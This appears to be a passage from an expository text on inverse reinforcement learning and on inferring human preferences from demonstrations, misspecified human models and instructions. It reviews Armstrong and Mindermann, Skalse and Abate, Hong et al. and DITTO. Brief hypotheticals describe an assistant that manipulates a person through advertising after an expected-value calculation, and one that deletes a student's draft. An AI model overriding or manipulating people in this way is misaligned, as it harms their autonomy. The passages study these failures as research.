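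Suppose the slowness and lowness rewards each start with a probability of 50 per cent. Demonstrations on the low rack are equally likely under both rewards, so no number of them changes these probabilities. On the raised rack, an expert who values slowness chooses the glide with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e³·⁵), or 62 per cent, while one who values lowness chooses it with probability 3 per cent. A single demonstration of the glide therefore raises the probability of the slowness reward to about 95 per cent.

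If the prior also includes the equal split, with a third of the probability for each candidate, the same demonstration raises the probability of the slowness reward to only 75 per cent. The equal split still has 22 per cent, which matters because the jerk scores highest under it. The posterior depends on which rewards the researcher considered, and the researcher can't tell from it whether all of them are wrong.

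A robot also has to decide how to act on the posterior. Before any demonstration on the raised rack, when slowness and lowness each have a probability of 50 per cent, the glide has an average reward of 2 and the jerk 3.5. The jerk also has the better worst case. A robot that maximises either the average or the worst-case reward would therefore choose the jerk and still endanger the plate. The posterior helps more if the robot asks for another demonstration before it moves whenever the possible rewards rank the two motions differently.

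These calculations are easy for buttons and racks with two or three candidate rewards. With a neural network, each candidate is a setting of thousands of weights, and computing its likelihood means solving or approximating a planning problem. Training several networks from different random initial weights is a substitute that takes less computation. If the learned rewards lead to different motions on the raised rack, the demonstrations have probably left part of the reward undetermined. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks with the same structure, regularisers and demonstrations can all be wrong in the same way.

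## From a fitted reward to a person's preferences

Networks trained on the same demonstrations can all be wrong in the same way, partly because they share an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions, usually the maximum-entropy model. If the aim is to build a robot that can place a plate, this assumption only has to produce a useful reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this aim from finding out what the person wants. For the second aim, a wrong assumption about how people turn preferences into actions leads to wrong conclusions about those preferences.

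*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still submits it late. A method that assumes nearly rational choices has to treat this outcome as roughly what the student wanted, when the student actually underestimated the work. If the method instead wrongly assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on this reward might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

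### Every reward fits some way of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R explain an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy and every reward, such a planner exists, since a planner can ignore its reward and always return π.

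Someone who places a plate carefully in a rack could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

| How the person plans | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, with ordinary human errors | An unbroken plate in the rack |
| Perfectly, but only one step ahead | To make exactly these movements |
| As badly as possible, one step ahead | To avoid exactly these movements |
| Without regard to any reward | Nothing |

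All four predict the same behaviour. Most people would give the first explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the other three degenerate.

This ambiguity is worse than in the example with the green and red buttons, where swapping the wires resolved it because the observer knew how the expert planned. When the planner is also unknown, the swap does not help, because each description can be extended to fit whatever the person does afterwards. As a result, whatever an assistant does, its regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally) is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

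### Does simplicity help?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule favours the wrong pairs of planner and reward when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

A program for the true planner and reward can compute the person's policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into one of the degenerate pairs, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes. The degenerate pairs can therefore never be much longer than the true one. The true pair is probably much longer, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger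 for chocolate than for wine. The true pair must separate this bias from people's liking for chocolate, while a degenerate pair only has to reproduce the prices.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first half of this argument for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture the second. As evidence, they note that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which behaviour is rational, which would be surprising if the behaviour alone determined the answer. They have no formal definition of a reasonable explanation, so they cannot prove that every reasonable one is long.

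The first half of the argument also shows only that the explanations are close in length. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so even 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. For a simple program that plans perfectly towards one goal, the true explanation might be shorter than the degenerate ones by that much. The argument is stronger for people, because their errors take a long description.

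Even for the simple program, a preference for short programs gives little reason to choose R over −R as the reward, because a planner that maximises R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R, and the two descriptions have almost the same length. Counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, because one degenerate planner-reward pair has a trivial reward and another has a trivial planner.

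Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions, which define what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake and cannot be learned from observation. People make such assumptions whenever they judge one another. In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's confident bet while holding a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Both rewards explain her call, even though they are exact opposites.

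If Alice knows Bob's cards, watching her play would normally show whether she wants to win or lose, but only if we assume that she acts on her wishes when she knows the cards. If Alice were a program, we could also read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. That works only if a variable named "probability of winning" really holds that probability.

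Being almost right about the reward may not be enough either. Suppose an assistant can leave a person alone or use manipulative advertising to turn them into someone who pursues an easier goal. It assigns 95 per cent probability to the person's original reward staying valid after the manipulation, and 5 per cent to the new goal being what they would then truly want. Leaving the person alone is worth 10 under either hypothesis. Manipulating them is worth 6 under the first and 100 under the second, for an expected value of 10.7, so the assistant manipulates them. Armstrong and Mindermann derive the general form of this calculation and expect it to favour overriding people's choices quite often.

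### Modest assumptions about human error

The theorem allows any planner, including ones nobody would attribute to a real person. Shah and colleagues asked how little one would have to assume about the planner to infer the reward. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This rules out explanations that involve a different kind of irrationality for each task, but it still allows the explanation that the person consistently minimises −R. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

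The experiments used small navigation grids with good and bad locations, where a move sometimes sent the agent sideways. The demonstrators were programs with simulated biases. One planned only a few steps ahead, and others overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would succeed. Two discounted rewards too steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones, so a small reward nearby could draw them away from a large one. The naive version went to the small reward when it got close, while the sophisticated version predicted that it would do the same and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An algorithm that assumes near-rational planning could easily infer from that detour that the small reward is undesirable.

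To learn the bias, Shah and colleagues modelled the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers correspond to the sweeps of value iteration. When they knew the rewards for some tasks, they trained the network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour in those tasks. They then froze the network and adjusted the unknown rewards in the other tasks until the predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations. When they knew no rewards, they trained the planner and the rewards together while pushing the planner towards optimality.

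Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this inaccuracy was much larger than the gain from modelling the bias, even when the network could train on tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

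In principle, the assumptions that Shah and colleagues add avoid the impossibility theorem by excluding the degenerate explanations. Their method helps less when demonstrations are scarce, because learning how a person errs requires behaviour from many tasks, and five demonstrations of one task are not enough. The assumption that the planner is constant across tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people have different habits and rules of thumb in different areas of life.

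### Which errors each model tolerates

An imperfect model of the demonstrator would do little harm if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) determined exactly which errors the three standard models tolerate, assuming unlimited data. The first model assumes a perfect expert. The second assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q*), where Q* is the action's value if all later choices are optimal and β sets how reliably the expert chooses well. The third assumes a causal maximum-entropy expert, who values each action on the basis that later choices will also be partly random.

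| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | None | None; the ranking is ambiguous even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Causal maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

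The difference between the last two models matters because most methods for learning neural rewards use maximum entropy. Suppose a person can eat at a restaurant that serves one dish, worth 1, or a food court that serves ten, each worth 1.2. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses the food court 55 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy model adds log 10, or 2.3, to the value of the food court because it offers ten choices. With the restaurant's dish held at 1, the model fits the 55 per cent only if each dish at the food court is worth −1.1. Maximizing the learned reward then means choosing the restaurant, although the food court has the better food and the person chose it more often.

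None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong value to give a roughly correct reward, but they could test only whether rewards were equivalent. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between rewards. This distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

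Suppose a person can reach a destination directly or through a halfway point. Any reward can be altered by adding 900 for going to the halfway point and subtracting 1,000 for the step from there to the destination. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so two people with this discount factor behave identically if one has the original reward and the other has the altered one. But if the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.91, the detour is worth 10 less under the altered reward than under the original, which can reverse the ranking of the two routes. The algorithm cannot tell the two people apart, so the reward it learns must be wrong about at least one of them.

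A mistake about the dynamics causes a similar problem, because rewards with the same average lead to the same behaviour, as in the gripper example. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for every result then has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for either diagonal. If steps to the left earn the opposite rewards, the two reward functions produce the same behaviour on this floor. But if the algorithm assumes that steps never slip, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

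These are worst-case results, and the worst case can be contrived. The altered reward for the two routes needed values of 900 and −1,000 to exploit an error of 0.01. A penalty on large rewards would make an algorithm unlikely to choose it, and few people have such preferences. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of rewards can break their guarantee and that restricting the set of possible rewards may restore it. However, the restricted set must include the person's true reward, and we cannot confirm this from behaviour.

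Skalse and Abate also considered errors in the observed policy. If a person's reward for pressing one of two buttons is 0.01 higher than for the other, the Boltzmann model predicts that they will press it 50.25 per cent of the time. If the reward is 0.01 lower, the prediction is 49.75 per cent. Opposite preferences can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate consider this example harmless by itself, since such weak preferences hardly matter, but they prove that excluding small rewards does not solve the problem. The result applies to learning from few demonstrations because a handful of recordings always gives an inexact estimate of the policy, even when the model of the person is perfect.

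### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also starts with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, the paper shows how to construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong.

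In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown parameter θ determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. The observer sees one choice, such as 0.9, and infers that the person likes high numbers. But when θ is below 0.001, meaning the person likes low numbers, they are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose a number within a tiny distance of 0.9. The window is so narrow that this deviation hardly changes their overall behaviour, yet it reverses the correct inference from this one observation. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic, since the deviation has to occur exactly where the observer has data.

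They therefore looked for a condition that excludes such cases and found one in strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a curve with a single peak as the reward's parameters change. It rules out, for example, a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*‖π̃)]

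where θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter, θ* the true one, π* the person's policy, π̃ the model's policy, and c measures how sharply the curves bend. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

Hong and colleagues also bounded the right-hand side for particular biases. If a person uses a discount factor of 0.8 and the model uses 0.9, with five actions and rewards between −1 and 1, their formula gives an upper bound of 50 on the KL divergence. For comparison, the divergence between pressing a button 80 per cent of the time and pressing it half the time is only 0.19. The bound shows that the error vanishes as the model improves, but it is too loose to indicate much about the size of the error in a given case.

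The experiments give more information about the size of the error in the reward, which was small whenever the error in the model of the person was small. In three grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer stopping point worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, the unknown parameter was the pad's position, and the simulated people misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play.

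Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real players and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumes skilled play would therefore place the pad too close to the middle. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated behaviour into the model, the pad's inferred position became steadily more accurate.

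This test covers only one path from a wrong model to the right one, because the improved models were all mixtures of skilled play and the imitation policy. The researchers inferred only one number and assumed that the data determined it uniquely. Skalse and Abate criticise this assumption, which rarely holds in practice. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but have opposite meanings.

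The two groups' results are compatible because they concern different sets of rewards. With one or two well-chosen parameters, a better model of the person probably gives a better reward. The guarantee does not extend to the neural networks that replaced hand-chosen features. Swapping two hidden units and their connections changes the list of weights but not the reward or the policy. If each action's probability were strongly log-concave in the weights, the weights halfway between these two settings would make every action more probable, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1.

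### Irrational behaviour as evidence

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that some kinds of irrational behaviour reveal more about a demonstrator's reward than optimal behaviour does, provided the algorithm models the irrationality correctly.

Suppose a person walks along a street with a small shop three steps away and a much better one ten steps away. A far-sighted person heads for the better shop whether the small one is slightly pleasant or slightly unpleasant, so an observer learns little about the small shop. Someone who looks only four steps ahead enters the small shop if it is pleasant and walks past if it isn't. An observer who knows about this limit can therefore learn whether the person finds the small shop pleasant, which optimal behaviour would have hidden, but learns less about the better shop. If the person enters the small shop, an observer who assumes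 far-sighted planning would wrongly conclude that it is the better one.

Chan and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake in randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task. They compared an algorithm that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between kinds of irrationality, so knowing how a person errs mattered more than whether the person erred. With few demonstrations, the observer has little data from which to learn the type of error and must learn it from another source.

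### Telling the algorithm what matters

*Masked IRL* (2025) gets more information from the person by combining demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. A large language model uses both to produce a mask, a list of the state components that matter for the task. During training, an extra loss penalises the reward network if its reward changes when only irrelevant components change. If the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstrations to try to clarify it. Because the reward network takes the instruction as an input, a single network can share what it learns across many preferences.

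In the plate example, demonstrations on the low rack could not distinguish a preference for slow motion from a preference for low motion. The instruction "move it slowly" would remove the need for a demonstration on a second rack by letting the language model mark speed as relevant and height as irrelevant. The network could then no longer reward low motions, and the robot would move slowly into the raised slot.

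For linear rewards, Abbeel and Ng's bound suggests that removing irrelevant features can reduce the number of demonstrations needed several times over. If a mask reduces 15 features to three, the bound falls from about 19,000 demonstrations to about 2,900. The bound is very loose, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the possible reduction.

The saving depends on the mask being right. "Be careful with the plate" could mean moving it slowly or keeping it low, and the demonstrations fit both readings, so the language model would have to rely on what people usually mean. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the model learned it from text. The assumption will often be correct, but if this person has a reason to keep plates low, such as a shelf of glasses above the rack, a mask that excludes height would work against every later demonstration of that preference.

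### Comparisons and corrections

A person can also compare two motions, such as videos of the glide and the jerk on the raised rack, or correct the robot while it moves. Pushing the arm upwards when it starts the jerk, for example, implies that they prefer the new motion to the planned one. Corrections are especially useful because people tend to make them where the learned reward is producing bad motions.

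In the earlier calculation with three candidate rewards, one demonstration of the glide on the raised rack raised the probability of the slowness reward from a third to 75 per cent. If the person judges videos by the same exponential rule, choosing the glide over the jerk provides the same evidence as that demonstration, and a second independent choice raises the probability to 92 per cent.

Comparisons are less efficient when there are many candidate rewards. Each answer to a two-option question can at best halve the number of candidates, so picking one reward out of a thousand takes at least ten answers. A single demonstration can in principle do this if each of the thousand rewards would lead to a different motion. The number of demonstrations a comparison replaces therefore depends on whether the existing demonstrations distinguish the rewards in question.

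Interpreting either kind of evidence still requires a model of the person. Someone watching a video may prefer the jerky motion because it finishes sooner, and may not notice the force on the plate. Someone pushing an arm may push too far. The model also has to include the alternatives the person had in mind, and Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that getting these alternatives wrong can be catastrophic. For example, a person who believes the arm can't lift the plate any higher may leave a low motion uncorrected even if they dislike it.

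The impossibility theorem also applies to words and answers, because giving an instruction or choosing a video is behaviour too. An observer could explain every answer by supposing that the person always says the opposite of what they want. Comparisons and instructions are useful because it is easier to accept that people mostly mean what they say than that they plan their movements almost perfectly.

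### Adapting a language model to one writer

The same questions arise when the demonstrations are pieces of writing. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh et al., 2024) introduced DITTO, which adapts a language model to one person using fewer than ten examples of their writing. DITTO first fine-tunes the model on the examples. It then has the model write drafts for the same tasks and trains it on comparisons that always rank the person's example above the draft. A few examples can produce many comparisons this way, although the person doesn't make any of them.

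In a user study, each participant specified four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and supplied demonstrations. Participants then judged emails that the different methods generated for two test tasks. The table shows how often they preferred each method's email.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 55.5% |
| Putting the examples in the prompt | 51.6% |
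| A prompt that the participant wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| A plain prompt without examples | 27.3% |

In the user study, DITTO's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. In benchmark tests, its lead was also significant, except over GPT with examples in the prompt on one dataset, CMCC. The win rates in the user study average 50 per cent, as they would if every pair of methods had been compared equally often. If so, DITTO's 68.8 per cent includes easy wins over the plain prompt, so it is not its win rate against the next-best method.

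The low score for the participants' own prompts is interesting given *Masked IRL*. Participants could say what they wanted and revise their instructions after seeing the results, yet they liked the resulting emails less than those based on examples. For writing, examples seem to convey things that people find hard to put into words.

It is less clear that DITTO inferred anyone's preferences. Its training signal comes from the difference between the person's text and the model's drafts, much as in adversarial imitation, so it can learn any consistent difference, including a habit the writer does not care about or would like to lose. To understand the participants' choices, Shaikh and colleagues analysed which words distinguished DITTO's emails from GPT-4's. This analysis can show a difference in style, but not whether the model learned the writer's reasons for it. The participants' judgements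 are stronger evidence because they show that people liked the results, not just that the results resembled their writing. But the test tasks were emails, like the demonstrations, so DITTO could have done well by copying style alone.

A writer's examples might all be short notes to close colleagues. The writer may value brevity, or may leave out the background only because colleagues already know it. Both explanations predict short emails to colleagues, but they predict different emails to a stranger. A model that has copied the style will write the stranger a short note too, while one that has learned that the writer wants to be understood will add the background.
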